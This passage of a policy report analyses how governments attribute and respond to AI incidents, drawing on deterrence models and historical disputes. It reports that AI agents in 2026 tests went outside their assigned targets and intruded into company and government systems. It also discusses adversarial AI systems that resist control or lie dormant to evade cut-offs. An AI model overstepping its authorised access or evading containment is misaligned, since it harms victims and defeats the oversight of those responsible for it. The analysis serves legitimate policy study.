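Some measures are equally useful whoever is responsible, so the decision to take them doesn't depend on *p*. The players in Robot Insurgency called these "no-regret" responses. They included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles.

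| Step | What the government needs to know first |
|---|---|
| Preserving records | That something happened |
| Isolating systems and replacing passwords | Which systems and passwords the attack may have reached |
| Patching | How the attack worked |
| Suspending an account at a model provider | Which account, but not who was using it |
| Withdrawing or retraining a model | Whether the model caused the harm, and why |
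| Prosecution, sanctions or a military strike | Who did it |

Patching or wiping a machine can destroy evidence needed for the later steps. Copying the disk and memory first usually avoids this, though it may delay the repair.

"No-regret" actions can also do harm. For example, cutting a hospital off from its network can hurt patients. The players didn't know which systems were most at risk, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or what the economic side effects would be. Private companies own most of the equipment, so officials would need their cooperation at short notice.

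Some containment also depends on a diagnosis. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which covers only catastrophic cases, distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. An accident, such as many agents competing for electricity until the supply fails, stops once someone disconnects the agents from each other, so it calls for circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. A system that deliberately resists control will adapt, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of escalating measures.

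He also thinks the response should work even when nobody can verify what is happening, which is difficult if the right response depends on the cause. A reasonable compromise is to trip the circuit breakers first and watch what happens. If the activity stops, the harm is under control for the moment. If the agents try to get around the cut-off, officials learn something about the cause. An adversarial system might also stay inactive until the restrictions end, so inactivity doesn't prove that the incident was an accident.

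### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show mathematically that a government that detects more attacks doesn't always deter more of them. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack occurred and who launched it. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty party and does so when sufficiently sure, a rule equivalent to the threshold above.

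If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often.

To illustrate how better detection can backfire, Baliga and colleagues call the defender Iran and the attackers Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent, and both have equally many opportunities. Iran's ability to recognise the attacks changes as follows:

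| Attack by | How it looks to Iran at first | How it looks after detection improves |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | One third unnoticed, two thirds Israeli | One third Saudi, two thirds Israeli |
| Saudi Arabia | One third unnoticed, one third Israeli, one third Saudi | No change |

At first, an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli about 76 percent of the time, and one that looks Saudi is always Saudi. Iran therefore retaliates in both cases. After the improvement, Iran notices every Israeli attack, but deterrence collapses:

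1. An attack that looks Saudi is now Saudi only about 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops retaliating for these attacks.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer has anything to fear and attacks at every opportunity.
3. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi. The chance that Israel is behind one of them falls to about 62 percent, so Iran stops retaliating for these too.
4. Israel also starts attacking at every opportunity.

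The collapse depends on Iran starting at 76 percent certainty, just above the 75 percent threshold. The example therefore shows that better detection can weaken deterrence, not that it usually does. Baliga and colleagues also prove that some improvements always help, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose perpetrators the defender can correctly identify.

A strong clue can also backfire when investigators don't find it. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. If they then investigate an attack from a North Korean server and the code isn't there, they may be less willing to blame North Korea than they would have been had they not known about the code.

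For AI incidents, the model suggests a risk in monitoring tools that recognise an agent's attack but give no information about its operator. Such tools would still be worth having, because a victim who notices an intrusion can stop it. But they could give governments many more ambiguous cases to judge, so investment in tracing accounts should keep pace with investment in detection.

### When a victim declines to accuse anyone

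A government may keep quiet even if it knows who attacked it. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains why with a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, for instance because the victim can retaliate or because exposure would damage the attacker's alliances. The victim may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

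| | Attacker is vulnerable | Attacker isn't vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim blames the attacker** | Victim gains *g* | Victim loses *C*, for example by looking powerless |
| **Victim stays silent** | Victim loses *n*, for example through public anger | Victim loses *n* |

Let *v* be the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. Blaming has an expected value of *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C*, and silence has a value of −*n*, so blaming is better if *v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

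Suppose that *C* is 8, *g* is 2 and silence carries no penalty. The victim should then accuse only if it is more than 80 percent sure that blame would hurt. If public anger raises the penalty for silence to 6, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Public anger can therefore make a foolish accusation rational without any change in the evidence.

Edwards and colleagues use the model to explain why Syria didn't immediately acknowledge Israel's attack on a nuclear facility it was building, or blame Israel for it. Syria presumably knew who had done it, but an accusation without retaliation would have made it look weak. They conclude that better attribution rarely helps a victim whose attacker has nothing to fear from blame. In the model, such an attacker always attacks, even if stronger defences reduce its gain. The victim can only limit its own losses, for example by calming public anger. But when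 two countries can hurt each other, better attribution on both sides makes peace more stable.

The variable *v* is not the probability of guilt, and the model excludes cases in which a victim knowingly accuses the wrong party. A government facing a disputed AI incident has to ask both whether the suspect did it and whether an accusation would achieve anything. According to the paper, an accident or a third party can also start a conflict between two countries that had been at peace. An agent that escapes from a company's test and attacks a foreign ministry could start such a conflict if the ministry blamed the company's government.

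### What the public will support

Public anger depends on what people believe about the culprit, although the model represents it as a single number. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,025 Americans, respondents were less willing to support retaliation when the attribution was less certain. They gave the benefit of the doubt much more readily to allies than to rivals. In *Pick Your Poison*, Jardine and Porter conclude from a similar experiment that uncertainty makes attacks harder to deter but also helps limit escalation by reducing support for the most severe responses.

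The timing of attribution may matter as well. *Responding to uncertainty* argues that how covert an attack is, meaning how certain the attribution is and when it comes, affects escalation more than the type of attack or the damage. The earlier surveys it reviews found less support for retaliation after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects, but considerable support if people had died.

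Schulzke (2018), in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, is more pessimistic. He argues that people who can't identify a culprit on their own depend on a few explanations from political leaders and tend to blame familiar enemies. Over time, this encourages conspiracy theories and makes it harder for voters to hold governments to account. Fear adds to the problem. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the political scientist Ryan Shandler says that even a minor attack can change how people see the world, partly because they don't know who is behind it.

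The surveys and Schulzke's argument are compatible. In an experiment, researchers tell respondents how certain the attribution is, but after a real attack, people mostly learn this from their government, which can leave out its doubts. The restraint the surveys found therefore depends on leaders admitting they aren't sure.

### Two outbreaks with disputed origins

Governments have more experience with lasting uncertainty about the causes of disease than about the causes of AI incidents. In two famous disease cases, the country with the best evidence was also a suspect.

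#### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. If so, the Soviet Union was probably violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

Many of the steps local officials took didn't depend on the cause, such as treating patients with antibiotics, vaccinating tens of thousands of residents and having buildings washed. But the official explanation also misdirected some of the effort, as inspectors confiscated and burned meat and posters warned people about sick animals.

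The United States raised its suspicions publicly in March 1980, and the Soviet Union repeated the story about meat. The convention had no inspectors who could settle the matter. Both countries remained members, and the Soviet weapons programme continued in secret. In 1986, the convention's members agreed to exchange information every year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. They could do this without agreeing on what had happened in Sverdlovsk, but nobody could check the declarations.

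The Soviet account also persuaded some careful outsiders. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson considered it plausible after Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief during the outbreak, admitted that the military was to blame. Meselson and his colleagues could then visit and map where the victims had been in the daytime. On a single day, April 2, most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that victims had inhaled the spores.

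The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak. The release was an accident, but it came from an illegal state programme, so a complete answer had to include both facts. Investigators could establish both because the government changed and because the people who wanted to hide the evidence did not control some of it, such as the weather records and the pathologists' samples.

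#### COVID-19

The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. One explanation is that the virus passed to people from wild animals, probably at a market. Another is that it escaped during research in the city. Chinese officials have also suggested that it came from abroad. In early 2021, a team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general said the possibility needed further investigation.

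American intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. In 2021, four of them favoured a natural origin with low confidence, and the FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy came to favour the laboratory explanation in 2023, and the CIA did in January 2025, both with low confidence. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China hadn't provided the information it needed.

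Governments closed borders and bought vaccines while the origin of COVID-19 was unresolved. In May 2025, the WHO's member states adopted an agreement on preparing for future pandemics, although they still had not agreed on the origin of the last one. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, did not take part. Asking about the origin could also harm a country's trade. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and the next month China imposed tariffs of about 80 percent on Australian barley, which it said were a response to unfair pricing.

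Some American authorities penalised Chinese institutions without proving where the COVID-19 virus came from. In 2023, the federal government cut off funding to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, partly because the institute hadn't handed over laboratory records. In 2025, a federal judge awarded Missouri more than $24 billion in a lawsuit against China, which China didn't contest. The only remaining claim in the lawsuit was that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment.

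This approach could work for AI incidents. If the law requires a company to keep its agents' records and share them after an incident, a court can punish the company for withholding them even if nobody can establish what the agents did. The approach is much less effective against a foreign government, which can ignore the penalty, as China has ignored Missouri's.

### Could a state blame a runaway AI?

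*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that cyberattacks are hard to deter partly because attackers already count on being able to claim innocence. The accidents of 2026 have made it easier to believe a claim that an AI system acted on its own, and each real accident at an AI company gives intelligence services slightly better cover. In the previous section's calculation, which used invented numbers, making autonomous intrusions ten times more common reduced the probability of a state operation from 36 to 18.5 percent on the same evidence. This resembles the effect that Baliga and colleagues describe.

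But a state that blames a runaway AI has to admit the agent was its own, which is a serious disadvantage compared with a flat denial. The excuse is therefore most useful to a government that investigators have already caught. As discussed earlier, it probably wouldn't free the state from legal responsibility, though it might persuade the victim not to retaliate.

Governments have tried similar excuses before. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States claimed it was a weather research aircraft whose pilot had had oxygen trouble. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that he had the pilot, alive. A captured copy of an AI agent might also help expose a false excuse, although it couldn't confess as a pilot could. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that defenders could inspect an attacking agent to predict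 its behaviour, although this would be of little use if the attacker could still update it. The agent's instructions would be the most useful part for an inquiry into intent, but a careful operator wouldn't leave them on the victim's machines.

The opposite mistake, disbelieving a true explanation, is at least as worrying. In February 2023, a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian airship blown off course, and the United States called it a surveillance balloon and shot it down. American officials later said that it had been built for spying, but that winds may have carried it off its planned route and that it hadn't collected intelligence over the country. China's story was false about the balloon's purpose but possibly true about its route. A state whose AI agent exceeded its orders would be in the same position, and few people would believe the true part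 of its explanation.

The suspect's identity would matter as much as the evidence. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) links to a September report that OpenAI's models had accessed the government systems of Australia, a close American ally. Judging by how the American respondents treated rivals, a Chinese company that gave the same explanation for the same intrusion would probably have met with far more suspicion.

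An honest government can make itself more believable by doing something that a guilty one would avoid. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an intrusion was an accident. The following figures are again invented:

| What the suspect does | Chance if it was an accident | Chance if it was deliberate | Resulting probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it was an accident | 95% | 50% | 32% |
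| Gives outside experts the agent's full records | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| Refuses to give them the records | 50% | 95% | 12% |

A government's statement alone is weak evidence, because an honest government and a guilty one would both make it. Opening its records is much stronger evidence, provided that the experts can compare them with the victim's own logs, since a forged transcript would have to match thousands of recorded actions. Refusal is only weak evidence of guilt, because an honest government might also want to hide what its agents can do or what they were legitimately working on. Smith and colleagues' players wanted a back channel to China for incidents involving a rogue AI agent. The two governments could also use such a channel to agree in advance on which records each would show the other.

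### After the disclosures of 2026

Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, and within days OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. The authorities still responded hesitantly, because they had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

Congress reacted first. By August 6, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security had asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group. Advocacy groups had asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. By mid-September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened his own inquiry.

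*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that the FBI hadn't publicly announced any investigation by September 24. FBI Director Kash Patel had called the attacks "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing. He suggested that the FBI would focus on people who created models to commit crimes, which would leave out companies whose tests went wrong. Attorney General Todd Blanche said his department would investigate anyone in AI who broke the criminal law. President Trump resisted calls for more oversight but planned to appoint an AI czar and a task force.

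#### Why intent is hard to prove

An executive order directs prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, against people who break into computers with the help of AI. According to Johnson, Justice Department rules require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. At OpenAI, the agents knew that they were outside their assigned targets, but nobody has shown that any employee knew this during the attack.

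Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the OpenAI case would read like an indictment with a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The comparison illustrates well how serious the conduct was, but changing the words also adds the missing element, which is intent that courts can attribute to the company. American courts can treat an employee's intent as the company's, but no established rule lets them do the same with a model's. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

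Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Part of the Act covers reckless damage, but only when it follows intentional access, so the same obstacle remains. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

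Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know one could happen. After several incidents, he thinks, it would be hard to say that the next company acted unknowingly. This is a strong argument about what companies should foresee, but a weaker one about hacking law, because knowing that an agent might escape a test isn't the same as knowing that it is entering a particular company's server. The argument would be stronger in a civil negligence case.

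Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to someone who keeps a tiger in a cage without a lock. The traditional American rule is harsher than his comparison implies. A tiger's keeper is generally liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked, and nobody has to prove intent or carelessness. Congress could apply a similar rule to agents that can break into computers, so that victims could recover their losses without a debate about what the company knew. Developers would object that the rule would discourage the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the AI companies are asking for the opposite, an exemption from liability, which he has opposed.

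State authorities acted before the federal government had settled the criminal question. Several sent subpoenas, and California sued OpenAI in November. Civil law gave them more options, since they could ask whether the company had been careful enough without proving that anyone meant to break in.

### Paralysis or a convenient culprit

People who worry about attribution tend to fear either that a government will do nothing while the harm continues because it hasn't identified a culprit, or that its leaders will name whichever culprit suits them.

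Some evidence supports the fear of paralysis. The players in Robot Insurgency couldn't choose among incompatible responses, and the European officials debated what they were facing instead of dealing with it. After Sverdlovsk, the United States had a correct theory for more than a decade and could do little with it. But in all these cases, the measures that stalled needed agreement from colleagues, allies or the suspect. Doctors and network engineers can usually start work without such agreement.

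A single government can name a culprit, and it is most tempted to do so in the first days, when outsiders have seen almost none of the evidence. On March 11, 2004, three days before a general election in Spain, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed ETA, the Basque separatist group. An attack by ETA would have helped the governing party, which had been tough on the group. An attack by Islamists would have reminded voters of the party's unpopular support for the war in Iraq. At Spain's request, the United Nations Security Council condemned ETA by name the same day. Police soon found evidence that pointed to Islamists and made their first arrests before the vote. The government lost the election, and many voters felt that it had misled them.

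The Spanish government's accusation collapsed quickly because its own police were free to follow the evidence and the press reported what they found. With an AI incident, the evidence may be on a foreign company's servers or in classified files, so a convenient accusation could last much longer. Such an accusation is therefore the more serious danger in the early days. Paralysis becomes the greater danger later, once the public has lost interest and the suspect has no reason to cooperate.

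If governments set thresholds for action in advance, leaders would find it harder to accuse on weak evidence or to ignore strong evidence. One objection is that attackers would try to stay just below a published threshold. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit to a policy beforehand, but that the best policy may include promising to retaliate less than it otherwise would after some attacks whose origin is especially unclear.
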